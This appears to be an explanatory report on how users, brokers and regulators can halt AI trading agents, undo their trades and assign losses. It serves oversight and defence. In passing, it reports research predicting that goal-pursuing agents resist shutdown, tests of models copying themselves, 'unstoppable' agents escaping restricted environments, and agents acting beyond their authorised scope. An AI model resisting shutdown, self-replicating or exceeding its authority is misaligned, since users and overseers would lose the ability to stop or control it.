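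The FPC took a more measured view that month, finding that firms still made limited use of agents in the most important financial functions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). It wanted safeguards to be strengthened as firms give agents more authority, and warned that agents could speed up market stress even if each one worked as intended. In an October survey by the Bank and the FCA, 46% of full-survey respondents had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

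A central stop could also block an agent's payments instead of its trades. Denton, a member of the Bank's staff writing in a personal capacity, suggests in the blog post *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* that cutting an agent off from banks and card networks could serve as a kill switch. He accepts that agents with crypto wallets could trade outside those networks, although they would still need regulated firms to turn crypto into ordinary money.

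There are good reasons to be wary of stopping all agents at once:

- Exchanges would have to know which orders come from agents, and a customer's outside agent may send orders through the same account as the customer.
- A halt removes agents that are buying as well as those that are selling, so prices could fall further if other trading continues.
- Traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it starts, which could bring on the crash it is meant to prevent.
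- Liquidation bots on blockchains would keep working. A halt that reached only regulated firms could leave their customers unable to top up their loans, much like the user with $1,000 in reserve.
- Anyone who broke into the control could freeze a whole market.

Kohli's results also favour varied rules over a central limit. The tightest cap on agents' combined trading took effect on more than half the days, so it would have interfered with a lot of ordinary trading. Once agents had different thresholds and spread out their trades, a moderate cap took effect on only 0.7% of days. Kohli still considers market-wide circuit breakers necessary, but warns that they act late.

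A central stop is most justified when one widely used model is faulty, because a regulator or the model's provider may notice the pattern before any user does. Even then, halting only that model's agents would do less damage than halting every agent. The 2010 pause in E-mini trading was similarly narrow and lasted five seconds. A longer halt for agents would need to let them cancel orders and repay loans.

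## Stopping an agent by hand

A user normally needs to stop only one agent, whereas a market-wide halt would stop thousands. The user can stop an agent that has broken no rule, provided that the right to stop it does not depend on a breach, the control is outside the agent, and the halt works without the agent's cooperation. Under those conditions, the ROAR user could have stopped the agent after any of its ten purchases. However, no breach alarm would have prompted the user to act, because the agent had broken no rule, and a halt would have prevented only later purchases.

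### What makes a halt effective

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, someone who has authorised another to act for them can revoke that authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) applies this principle to AI agents. The person revoking authority does not normally have to prove misconduct, although a contract may make it expensive to leave early. Robinhood customers can disconnect an agent at any time, according to The Decoder. Before signing up with another service, users should check for terms that remove this freedom, such as a clause that allows termination only after a breach.

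Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, divides the problem of stopping a machine into four questions: what people can interrupt, who may do it, what evidence they need, and whose knowledge counts. The user of a private account may stop the agent at any time, without evidence, on their own judgement. If a company's wallet needs two signatures for any change, the company could require two people to approve restarting the agent or raising a limit, but let either of them stop it alone.

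People do not always use a stop button, even when they need no permission. Perez describes a fatal escalator accident at a station near Boston in February 2026, in which riders passed the trapped man for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button beside them. A user whose agent is following its policy may hesitate too, so it helps to decide beforehand what will prompt a stop, such as "I can't explain why I would want the last trade".

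An unnecessary halt costs little in the $10,000 crypto account, which has no loans. At 60% annual volatility, ether typically moves about 3% in a day, so postponing $2,000 of purchases by a day raises or lowers their cost by about $63.

Typing "stop trading" into the agent's chat window may not stop it. The model may not read the message until it finishes its current task, or it may agree but leave a scheduled job running. A capable agent might resist. Perez cites theoretical work predicting that systems pursuing a goal will tend to avoid shutdown, and controlled tests that reproduced this behaviour. He concludes that protection has to come from outside the agent, which is also where spending limits belong. A retail trading agent is more likely to crash or misread the message than to resist, but an outside control works in all three cases.

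A control outside the agent can still fail if it is in the wrong place. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, tested stops on software that had already scheduled an action. The action still went through in two runs where they only cancelled the task and in one where they only withdrew the authority at its source. It failed when the receiving system also blocked anything sent under the old authority. These tests were small and used no real outside services, so they don't show how often halts fail in practice. They do suggest putting the block at the broker or in the account contract, where a trade takes effect.

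There are no good figures on how often people manage to stop trading agents. Perez had two language models from different companies classify reports from the AI Incident Database, a collection of cases in which AI caused harm. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nothing stopped the system. When people had a chance to stop an agentic system but didn't, they mostly lacked the technical means. The 80% figure covers AI of all kinds, from deepfakes to robots. It is probably also too high, because an agent that someone stops in time rarely makes the news.

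### The procedure, in order

The user should write down the steps before starting the agent, with a link or phone number for each. The times below assume that the user is already logged in and has practised the steps.

| Step | Usual time | How it fails | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cut off signing, or disconnect the agent at the broker | Seconds | The agent has another key or login | The service refuses new requests, and no new trade appears for five minutes |
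| 2. Cancel open orders | Seconds at a broker, one block or more on a blockchain | An order fills first, or the user forgets a venue | Each order shows as "cancelled", not "cancellation pending" |
| 3. Revoke session keys and token allowances | One block or more for each transaction | There is no ether for the fee, or the agent's trades are ahead in the queue | The account contract no longer lists the key, and each allowance reads zero |
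| 4. Secure the assets | Minutes; up to a day or more for the proceeds of recent share sales | The address is wrong, or the assets are locked | The balance appears in an account the agent has never been able to use |
| 5. Deal with open positions | Hours or days | The user sells in a hurry, or a lender sells collateral first | Every loan and position has a decision and a date beside it |

The user has to cut off the agent before cancelling its orders, because a running agent can replace orders as fast as the user cancels them. The user should also make the assets safe before investigating what went wrong. Knight Capital's staff, for example, looked for the fault while the router kept trading.

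How to stop an agent depends on how it sends trades. At a broker, the user disconnects it in the app, and the broker then refuses its orders even if its software is still running. Robinhood also lets customers pause the agent, according to NDTV's *Robinhood Launches AI Agents That Can Trade Stocks For Users*. Disconnecting is safer in an emergency because a paused agent can be easier to restart by mistake. An agent that has the user's password may still be able to log in as the user, so the user should also change the password and log out every other device.

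On a blockchain, if the agent signs through a signing service, the user can set the service to refuse all requests, which takes seconds and needs no transaction. If the agent has the session key itself, there is no service to switch off, so the user has to start by revoking the key. If the agent has the account's main key, revocation won't help, and the user has to move the assets to an address with a new key before the agent spends them.

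Revoking an agent's session key doesn't cancel token allowances, which belong to the account rather than the key. An allowance lets a contract, such as an exchange's, take a certain token from the account up to a set amount. Some apps ask for an unlimited allowance so that the user doesn't have to approve each trade. An ordinary account needs a separate transaction to cancel each allowance. If the agent has left ten allowances on the same token, it is quicker to move that token to a safe address, where the allowances don't apply. The user should still cancel them before using the old address again.

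Revoking and moving assets both cost network fees. If the agent has spent all the ether at the address that pays those fees, the user could be unable to send a revocation. A user can avoid this by keeping a small reserve of ether, say $20 worth, at an address that only the owner's key controls. The safe address should also be ready in advance, because a user who copies a new one in a hurry may get it wrong.

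Most decisions about positions can wait until the agent has stopped and the remaining money is safe. A loan close to liquidation is the main exception, since repaying part of it may be more urgent than cancelling an old allowance.

### What a kill switch cancels

Article 12 of RTS 6, the EU regulation on algorithmic trading, requires firms to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, as an emergency measure, at every trading venue they are connected to. This includes clients' orders where applicable. A firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order, which lets it cancel one faulty algorithm's orders without cancelling the others.

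ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an official answer on the article, explains that a firm may combine switches and written procedures instead of having a single button that controls every system. A single decision must still be enough to withdraw all the orders, or any subset of them, immediately. If a firm does have one central button, ESMA recommends gradual procedures to limit the risk of disorderly markets.

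The duty covers only unexecuted orders, so trades that have already filled remain. If 60 shares of a 100-share order have filled when the firm uses its kill function, the firm can cancel only the remaining 40. Undoing the other 60 takes a new trade or a successful claim to reverse the original one.

Article 12 deals only with cancelling orders. An algorithm that is still running could send new ones a moment later, so a firm also has to disable it. The article does not give customers a right to make their broker use the function.

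Users can still apply ideas from the rule. If the agent has its own account, its orders are easy to identify, and users can cancel every order in that account without affecting their own trades. With a list of every venue the agent uses, they can decide once to stop the agent and then work down the list.

### The race to revoke a key

On a blockchain, revoking a session key is itself a transaction. The account contract accepts the key until a block includes the revocation, so the revocation must be processed before the agent's next trade to stop it. Sending the revocation first does not guarantee that. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal model of agents' authority in which a revocation takes effect when the network finalises it. The model does not specify the order of two pending transactions.

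Ethereum normally adds a block every 12 seconds. Suppose an agent makes one unwanted $500 purchase in each block, and the only control is the user's power to revoke its key. The user takes 60 seconds to notice and 20 seconds to sign the revocation, which then waits up to 12 seconds for the next block:

> time to revoke = 60 + 20 + (up to 12) = 80 to 92 seconds

If the first purchase is at zero seconds, the agent makes another every 12 seconds and has made seven by 72 seconds, before the user has sent anything. The revocation can enter the block at 84 seconds, but if the agent's next purchase comes earlier in the same block, it goes through as well. The agent therefore makes seven or eight purchases, worth $3,500 to $4,000. A low fee or a busy network could delay the revocation further and allow more purchases.

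Offering a higher fee usually gets a revocation processed sooner, because the computers that assemble blocks tend to put better-paying transactions first. But if the revocation and the agent's trades come from the same ordinary address, Ethereum processes them in order of their sequence numbers, so a revocation with the next unused number has to wait behind every trade the agent has already submitted, whatever its fee. The user should instead give the revocation the same number as the oldest waiting trade and a higher fee, so that it replaces that trade, and then replace the others in the same way. A session key on a smart-contract account may avoid this queue, but the user should check how their wallet handles it.

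Now suppose the agent makes a $500 purchase every second, on a chain fast enough to allow it. It would spend the account's $10,000 in 20 purchases, well before the user sends the revocation at 80 seconds. The $2,000 daily cap would stop the agent after four purchases, three seconds after the first.

The cap also stops the slower agent after four purchases, at 36 seconds. In both cases the agent has reached the cap before the user notices anything, so signing faster would not have prevented any purchases that day. Revoking the key prevents the agent from buying another $2,000 of ether the next day, which would bring the account to its $4,000 limit. If the user is asleep throughout, the cap still limits the first day's purchases to $2,000. The cap does not cover sales, so an agent that already had $4,000 of ether could sell it all at up to 3% below the quoted price, costing the user up to $120.

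A signing service avoids most of the race because switching it off doesn't require waiting for a block. Only the transactions it has already signed can still go through.

Ramil and colleagues also propose a compulsory delay between submitting a large trade and carrying it out. In their example, an owner lets an agent trade up to $50,000 for a limited time. If the delay is longer than the network needs to finalise a transaction, a revocation sent before the delay begins will take effect before the trade can. If the user learns of the trade only after the delay starts, the delay must also be long enough for them to notice the trade and sign the revocation. As with approval thresholds, an agent could avoid the delay by making many small trades.

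### What carries on after a halt

Once the user has withdrawn its authority, the agent can't start new trades, but some of what it has already started may continue.

| What continues | Why | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Signed intent orders | A solver may fill one at any time until it expires | Cancel it on the blockchain, remove the allowance or move the tokens |
| Transfers between blockchains | The tokens have left one chain but not yet reached the other | Find out which address will receive them and who has its key |
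| Loans | Interest builds up, and the lender can sell the collateral | Repay some of the loan or add collateral |
| Leveraged positions | Borrowing still multiplies gains and losses | Reduce or close the position |
| Scheduled jobs and helper agents | They run separately from the agent that started them | Withdraw their access and delete the jobs |

Some trading services let a user cancel a signed intent order by messaging the service. This is quick and free, but it relies on the service to withhold the order from solvers. A cancellation recorded on the blockchain prevents the contract from carrying out the trade, though it costs a fee and, like a revocation, works only if it is recorded before the trade. If the order expires within a few minutes, a user who has already moved the tokens can wait instead of cancelling.

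A transfer between blockchains can take from seconds to about a week. The user should note when the tokens are due and move them to safety when they arrive. The user should also check session keys on each chain, because revoking one on Ethereum does not revoke the agent's permission on Base.

Leveraged positions can become more dangerous once nobody is managing them. With a $1,000 stake and a position worth $5,000, a 10% fall costs $500, or half the stake. A 20% fall would wipe out the stake, though the exchange will usually close the position before then. The example policy forbids leverage, so a user who follows it avoids this problem.

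Stopping an agent that manages a loan may also remove a safeguard. The user with the $7,000 loan, for example, was relying on the agent to repay $1,000 if ether fell. After a halt, the user has to watch the price and make that payment if ether falls. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), which discusses how to shut down agents in test environments, recommends that if a service has to keep running, a trusted replacement should take over before the agent stops. Here the replacement could be a simple program with permission only to repay this loan. Perez distinguishes hard stops, which withdraw an agent's identity and authority, from soft stops, which take away most of its permissions or tools. A soft stop is enough only if something outside the agent enforces the remaining permissions.

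Stopping an agent can also set off new activity. *Safe AI Evaluation* gives the example of a program that starts a task when the agent's regular signal stops. In a trading account, a rule might sell everything if the agent sends no signal for an hour. The user would have to switch off that rule before stopping the agent to avoid triggering the sale. Keeping a list of every automatic rule, scheduled job and helper agent connected to the account would help the user find such triggers.

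The user can mark each item on the list as stopped, not stopped or unknown, the three outcomes that Zhu and Wang use. If a cancellation request times out, the outcome is unknown, because the order may still be open. Zhu and Wang point out that the Model Context Protocol, the standard that connects outside agents to Robinhood, treats cancelling a task as a request that may not take effect immediately. An acknowledgement of the request is therefore weaker evidence that an order is no longer open than the broker's own list of open orders.

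An agent may also stay connected after the user stops it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes revoking an agent's active session from removing its identity, and warns that a compromised agent may keep its registration and trusted connections if only the session is revoked. A user who does not plan to restart the agent should delete it from the broker's or wallet's list of connected apps. A user who plans to restart it should first issue a new key, delete old instructions from its saved notes and change whatever led to the halt. There is little official guidance on this. Of the 40 AI rules and policies that Perez examined, only seven included binding requirements on stopping, and none fully specified when a system may restart.

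### When there is no way to stop the agent

If an agent generated its own key, or its developer kept the only copy, the user has nothing to revoke. The user can stop sending it money and ask the company hosting the software to switch it off, but the company may refuse or may not know which program to stop. The issuers of some dollar-linked tokens, including Circle and Tether, can freeze tokens and do so when authorities request it under sanctions. A private user can't count on them to freeze tokens to stop a bad trading strategy.

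Some DeFi services lock deposits for days or months, so a user who stops new trades may still be unable to withdraw the money. If the agent locks $4,000 for 90 days and the user stops it on the second day, the user is still exposed to price changes for the other 88. The policy should therefore forbid deposits that the user cannot withdraw immediately, or cap them separately at an amount the user can afford to leave locked.

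A control may also be unavailable because its provider is down. If a signing service fails completely, the agent can't sign new trades either, though earlier orders may still fill. The danger is greater when a broker's app fails but the agent's connection keeps working, because the agent can keep trading. The user then needs another way to stop it, such as the broker's website or emergency phone line. For a blockchain account, the backup could be a second wallet app that uses the owner's key to send the revocation directly to the contract.

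In June 2026, the research group Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3) released a survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, that warns about "Unstoppable Autonomous Agents". Nobody can shut these agents down, and they may also have crypto wallets, social media accounts and other tools. Someone could build one deliberately, or an ordinary agent could escape its restricted environment and copy itself elsewhere. Unlike an ordinary platform, a decentralised system has no operator who can suspend a misbehaving agent or reverse a fraudulent payment. If no human directs the agent's transactions, it is also unclear whom the authorities could hold responsible.

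The evidence for the warning is mixed. The survey cites tests in which existing models copied themselves on the same machine, and others in which they failed to copy themselves onto outside infrastructure, partly because they struggled with identity checks. The July attack on Hugging Face, a month after the survey, is a stronger sign that agents can leave a restricted environment. But Hugging Face detected and stopped that attack without knowing where it came from.

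Many products sold as autonomous agents may not trade by themselves. The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence* reports on separate IC3 research that covered more than 1,900 projects and found no clear evidence of autonomous trading on most AI-agent crypto platforms. This doesn't rule out hidden trading, but it suggests that agents beyond anyone's control are still rare. Users are more likely to face a simpler version of the problem, in which an ordinary developer holds the only key to an agent's wallet.

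*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* discusses safeguards such as spending caps and automatic suspensions, but leaves open the question of which safety rules a blockchain can enforce. A cap set in a contract that the agent doesn't control can still work even if nobody can shut the agent down. If the agent owns the wallet outright, the user's only dependable limit is the amount they sent to it.

### A drill to run before funding the account

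The user can test the whole procedure with $50 before depositing the rest of the $10,000. For the test, the agent buys $1 of ether every minute under a $10 daily cap and leaves one order open at a price far below the market. On a blockchain, the open order should be a signed intent order, since those can survive a halt. The venue has to accept orders this small, and network fees will use up some of the $50.

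1. Ask a friend to send the word "stop" at an unannounced time during the week and to note when they sent it.
2. On receiving the message, work through the written procedure on a phone and record the time at the end of each step.
3. Count the trades that went through after the friend sent the message, and separately any after the agent was cut off.
4. Start the agent's software again without restoring its access, and have it try to buy another $1 of ether. The broker, signing service or account contract should refuse.
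5. Check that the open order is cancelled, the session key is gone, every allowance is zero and the remaining money has reached the safe account.
6. Look again after 24 hours for new trades, in case a scheduled job is still running.
7. Repeat the drill using only the backup route, as if the usual app were down.

If a trade goes through after step 1 of the stopping procedure, either the agent had already sent it or the agent still has a way to trade. The time on the order or signature should show which. If the agent placed or signed the trade after the cut-off, the user should not add more money until they have found and removed the agent's remaining access.

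Suppose the slowest run took four minutes from the friend's message to the revocation. An agent with no daily cap that bought $500 of ether in every block would have spent the whole $10,000 by then. If $2,000 of unwanted purchases is still too much, the user needs to lower the cap before funding the account.

Changing phones, wallets or agents can break a saved link or leave an old login active, so each change calls for another drill.

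## Undoing trades and settling who bears the loss

Stopping an agent does not undo its completed trades. The user gets the money back only if someone cancels a trade or pays compensation, and neither is likely when the agent traded at a fair price.

### When US markets cancel a trade

US markets can cancel a share trade that is "clearly erroneous". FINRA's *11891. General* defines this as an obvious error in a term such as the price, the number of shares or the security. In practice, the test is mostly about price. Many small customers' orders trade away from the exchanges, where FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* applies. Under this rule, an officer compares the trade with a reference price, normally the last one reported across the market, and can cancel it if the gap is large enough:

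| Reference price | Gap needed outside normal hours | Gap needed in normal hours, for shares without price bands |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 20% | 10% |
| Above $25 and up to $50 | 10% | 5% |
| Above $50 | 6% | 3% |

If an error affects twenty or more securities within five minutes, the gap must be at least 30%.

Most trades between 9:30 a.m. and 4:00 p.m. do not qualify for review. During those hours, US markets keep trades in most shares within price bands, which are limits set around a recent price. Nasdaq argued in a filing (SEC, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing*, 2022) that the bands prevent most bad trades, so trades inside them should stand. FINRA takes the same approach. Its exceptions include trades made during an official halt, and trades outside the bands that result from a firm's technical fault.

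Suppose ROAR last traded at $50, and at 7 p.m. an agent spends $2,000 on it at $54.50 a share. That price is 9% above the last trade, which isn't far enough off for the trade to be undone, so the user has lost about $165. A limit price 1% above the last trade would have kept the loss to about $20.

The ten ROAR purchases made after the false accounts came to light were all at market prices, so none would qualify. FINRA can also cancel several days of trades that all rested on the same badly wrong information about a security's issuance. False accounts probably don't count as that kind of information. Even if they did, FINRA cannot use this power on settled trades, and most of the ten would have settled by the time the price stopped falling.

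The rule gives customers no right to a review. An officer normally acts within 30 minutes of learning of a trade, so a user who sees an absurd price should call the broker immediately.

A cancellation can also hurt a user whose agent got the better side of a trade. Suppose another trader mistypes a price in the evening, and the agent buys 100 ROAR shares at $40 and resells them at $49 for a profit of $900. If FINRA cancels only the purchase, the user has sold 100 shares they do not own. If they buy those shares the next morning at $53, they lose $400 instead. A user can reduce this risk by forbidding the agent to trade at prices far from the last traded price, even when they look like bargains.

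### Getting money back on a blockchain

No official can cancel a completed blockchain trade. The user depends on the recipient to return the money, or on a company or project with special powers over the assets. Issuers of dollar-linked tokens can freeze them, but a freeze does not by itself return anything to the user. A DeFi project can choose to compensate people after a fault in its software, and Moonwell drew up a recovery plan after its pricing error.

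Someone who receives a transfer by mistake may agree to send it back, but a user whose agent bought ether from a liquidity pool has no such recipient to ask, because the pool belongs to many depositors and its contract worked as written.

### Trades at 250 times the market price

Courts can undo a contract that rests on a mistake, but only under strict conditions. The Singapore Court of Appeal applied these conditions to trades between computer programs in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

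Quoine ran a crypto exchange, and its own program placed about 98% of the exchange's market-making orders, which are standing offers for others to trade against. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but didn't update the program to match. The program could no longer get prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Over the next six days, the remaining orders gradually filled.

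By 19 April so few orders were left that Quoine's system miscalculated the positions of two customers who had borrowed ether. It flagged them as possibly unable to repay and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. B2C2, a trading firm, was soon offering that price. Its software used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether when it found too few other orders to work from. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

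In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin, when the ether was worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate. One of the buyers had only about 13.5 bitcoin, but Quoine's system did not check the balance and sold about 3,000 bitcoin on that customer's behalf. A simple balance check before each trade would have blocked most of this.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Under Quoine's terms, filled orders were irreversible. A notice on its website warned that Quoine might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that the notice was not part of the contract.

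Quoine also argued that the two customers had traded by mistake, believing they would pay something close to the market price. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knows it. Four of the five judges rejected the argument, finding that the customers were wrong about how the exchange would behave, not about the terms of the trades, because both programs had worked as designed.

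The four judges also considered what B2C2 knew. No person on either side had been aware of the trades as they happened, and both programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. The judges therefore asked whether the programmer knew that only someone making a mistake would ever accept his price, and whether he had set out to exploit that. They took into account anything he learned up to the moment of the trades.

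The programmer was B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen. The court accepted that he chose the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and to protect the firm in extreme conditions. The choice was opportunistic, but he did not plan to profit from other people's errors.

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. He found the answer in B2C2's own reaction, an email to Quoine at 6:15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority replied that the email showed only what Boonen thought after the trades, which was too late to matter.

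Mance's result seems fairer at 250 times the market price, but it is less clear how his test would work at twice the market price, where a trader might reasonably suspect a shortage instead of a fault. Traders also need to know quickly whether they own what they have bought. B2C2's software had resold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades.

B2C2 won on breach of contract but did not get the bitcoin back. The trial judge had declined to order its return because the price had risen so much since the trades, so B2C2 was left with a claim for damages.

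### What the case means for a user

The case is unlikely to help a user whose agent kept to its policy. The ROAR user was mistaken about the company's accounts, but not about the price or the number of shares, and the sellers had no reason to suspect anything. Even Mance's test would not help, because a reasonable trader would see no sign of a fault in ten purchases at market prices.

The majority also noted that the parties had chosen to trade through programs without bargaining for a right to review the results. A user who lets an agent trade without approving its trades makes much the same choice.

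The reasoning fits a fixed algorithm better than a language model, whose answers can vary between runs. A later court might therefore look at the user's instructions, the developer's design or the agent's records. The trial judge expected the law to develop as such disputes arose, particularly for AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

Even under the existing test, a court could undo an agent's trades if the user told it to look for obviously mistyped prices and buy before anyone corrected them, because the user set out to exploit mistakes. A court could also undo trades if the user discovered that the agent was profiting from someone's error and deliberately left it running.

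Courts in other countries do not have to follow the decision. Mance relied on equity, a body of rules that lets judges remedy unfair results, but the majority noted that English courts seem to doubt whether they can use it when only one party was mistaken. A user in England might have even less chance of undoing a trade than one in Singapore.

### What the platforms' terms leave with the customer

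A user who cannot reverse a trade may hope to recover the loss from the company that carried it out. Finder compared the public disclosures of five companies that offer agents or connections for them, including the online finance company SoFi and the broker Webull. All five leave investment losses with the customer:

| Service | What the terms leave to the customer | Protection built in |
|---|---|---|
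| Robinhood Agentic Trading | All the risk of the agent's trades | A separate account; support staff can compare the instruction with what the agent did |
| Public Agents | Judging whether a strategy is suitable, and checking the instructions before activation | The customer approves each agent before it starts |
| SoFi Composer | The final decision on every trade, and the risk of any departure from the strategy's logic | The customer sets rules in advance and can test them on past prices |
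| Coinbase for Agents | Full responsibility for trading, although the agent's output may be inaccurate | A separate account, with limits on capital, assets and trade size |
| Webull MCP Server | Checking order details and monitoring positions | Connects to the main account; the disclosures describe no separate one |

Customers accept the same responsibility at Webull as at Robinhood or Coinbase, in similar wording. But they may have far more at stake at Webull, because the agent connects to their main account.

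Comparing instructions with trades, as Robinhood does, could help if an agent bought the wrong share. In the case of ROAR, though, the comparison would show that the agent had followed its instructions. According to Finder, Robinhood's customers also bear the risk of what happens to their data once it reaches the AI provider.

A user probably has a stronger claim when the platform's controls fail than when the agent uses poor judgement. For example, a user might disconnect an agent at 10:02 and receive confirmation, only for the broker to accept a new order from it at 10:05. Or the broker might let through an order above a cap that it promised to enforce. How far the terms protect the broker depends on their wording and on local law. The user should keep the instruction, the policy, the order record and the confirmation of the disconnection, ideally outside the app.

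### Why SIPC does not cover an unwanted trade

The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC), a non-profit body, covers US brokerage customers when a broker fails and their assets are missing. The limit is $500,000 per customer, including up to $250,000 in cash. SIPC does not cover falls in the value of investments or losses from bad advice, according to Finder.

After the tenth ROAR purchase, the user had paid $1,000 for shares worth about $800. SIPC has no role as long as the broker is solvent and the shares are in the account. If the broker failed and the shares disappeared, SIPC would work to replace them, but it would not cover the $200 they had already lost in value.

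### What US regulators have said

FINRA's 2026 oversight report warns that agents may act "beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority", and Greg Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, repeats the phrase in a blog post (Ruppert, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*). It covers agents that break their policy as well as agents that follow it but act against the user's intent. Ruppert also notes that agents lack human employees' tacit knowledge, and that long chains of reasoning can make their results hard to trace. A user who complains about a trade may therefore struggle to prove why the agent made it.

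Ruppert's post reminds brokerage firms that existing rules still apply when they use AI. It creates no new legal requirements, so its warning does not give customers a new claim. The post mainly discusses agents that firms use themselves, and it is less clear how the rules apply when a customer brings an outside agent.

Seven Democratic members of the US House of Representatives asked the SEC about this on 23 June 2026. Their letter, from Foster and Sherman (2026) and five colleagues, contains 13 questions. Several bear directly on who pays for a loss:

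- whether a customer's use of an outside agent changes or removes any of the broker's duties
- what liability developers have when their agents trade for retail investors
- when an agent or its developer must register as a broker or investment adviser
- whether agents, or the people who provide them, must act in the user's best interest
- whether the SEC has required safeguards such as order-size limits, transaction records and a process for customer disputes.

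The letter also asks whether the SEC has enough power to deal with these risks or needs new laws from Congress, and requests answers by 31 July. No public reply had been reported when Finder published its comparison of the platforms' terms.

In October, the head of the SEC's Investment Management Division told investment advisers using AI not to "wait for regulators to hold your hands", warning that guidance may be "too limited and too late", as Jarvis (2026) reported for the legal news service Law360. Private users have even less reason to wait for clearer rules before setting limits.

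### Giving brokers more duties

Brokers could fairly easily provide the safeguards in the House letter. A broker already receives every order an agent sends it, so it could offer each customer a daily cap, keep a record of the agent's requests and set a deadline for answering complaints. These safeguards would help most when an agent malfunctions or a broker ignores a limit.

Making brokers pay for trades that follow the policy but go against the user's intent would be much harder. The broker sees an order for $100 of ROAR, but not why the customer wanted the shares or what they would think if they knew about the accounts. If the broker had to refund such trades, it would probably forbid most outside agents or charge every customer for the risk. It would be easier to require brokers only to enforce the limits a customer sets and to compensate the customer if they don't, because both sides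 could check whether a trade broke a limit.

### Registering agents or their developers

Registration as an investment adviser would bring duties to put clients first, disclose conflicts of interest and keep records. These duties could matter if, for example, a developer took payments to make its agent favour certain funds. Foster and Sherman note that AI firms have so far operated largely outside securities regulation.

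Registration does not by itself make the developer bear investment losses. Coinbase Advisor, a separate Coinbase product, needs the user's approval before it acts. It is registered with the SEC and owes its clients a fiduciary duty, meaning a legal duty to act in their interest, but according to Finder, its terms make customers fully responsible for their own trading.

Regulators would also have to decide whom to register. A company that sells an agent for trading shares is an obvious candidate. But the maker of a general-purpose model may not know that a customer has connected it to a brokerage account, and when a user runs a freely available model at home, there may be no company to register.

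### Compensation through the Agentic Risk Standard

The Agentic Risk Standard would arrange compensation in advance instead of leaving users to argue about liability afterwards. Researchers from Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and two companies, Virtuals Protocol and T54 Labs, published it on 8 April 2026. They argue that better models can make failures less common but cannot guarantee that users get their money back (Lichtenberg, 2026, *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*).

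The standard has three layers:

1. The user's fee for the service goes into escrow, where it stays until someone verifies that the agent has done the job.
2. The agent's provider posts collateral before the agent can use the user's money.
3. An underwriter can assess the risk, charge a premium and promise to reimburse the user if the agent fails.

Escrow is enough for a job such as writing a report, where the user risks little more than the fee. A trading agent has to spend the user's money before anyone can judge the result, so the underwriter matters more.

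The premium would depend heavily on how often the agent trades. Suppose, as in the earlier rule for approvals, that one purchase in 50 is unwanted and loses 20% of its value. The average loss is then 0.4% of the amount purchased. An agent that buys $4,000 of ether in a month would cost at least $16 to insure. One that repeatedly trades the same money, buying $2,000 a day, would cost about $240 a month. On a $10,000 account, that premium is 2.4% a month before the underwriter's costs, and few trading strategies could earn enough to cover it.

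These probabilities are guesses, and the paper identifies accurate pricing as the main obstacle. An underwriter would need records of many agents' failures, but a new model or a changed prompt could make old records misleading.

It would also need a definition of failure that does not depend on the user's word. Suppose an agent makes ten trades, five that gain $50 each and five that lose $50 each. A user who could declare the losing trades unwanted would keep $250 in profits and collect $250 from the underwriter. To prevent this, the underwriter would have to limit claims to failures it can check, such as buying the wrong token or accepting a price more than 1% below the market. Such cover would be useful for the session key described earlier, which allowed a swap with no minimum output. It would not cover ROAR, because the agent bought the right shares at the right price.

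### The case for leaving the loss with the user

Intent is hard to prove, which is a good reason to leave losses from permitted trades with the user. The user knows what they want, chooses the agent and the amount it can spend, and keeps any profit. They can also limit the loss at no cost by setting a $300 cap on ROAR, while an insurer or court would have to spend time working out whether the user wanted the fourth purchase. If brokers had to cover these losses, careful customers would end up paying for people who gave an agent their savings and a vague instruction.

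This argument is weaker when the user could not have known about or controlled the risk. A customer cannot inspect a commercial model or ensure that a broker's disconnect button works, and the provider may change the model without telling them. A fair arrangement would leave the user with losses from trades their policy allowed, and make a broker or developer pay when its own control failed or when it changed the agent without warning.

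Users would still have to show which kind of loss they had suffered. A dated copy of the policy and a record of every order would settle many of these disputes. Platforms could provide both automatically, since a customer who has just lost money may struggle to reconstruct what the agent was allowed to do.
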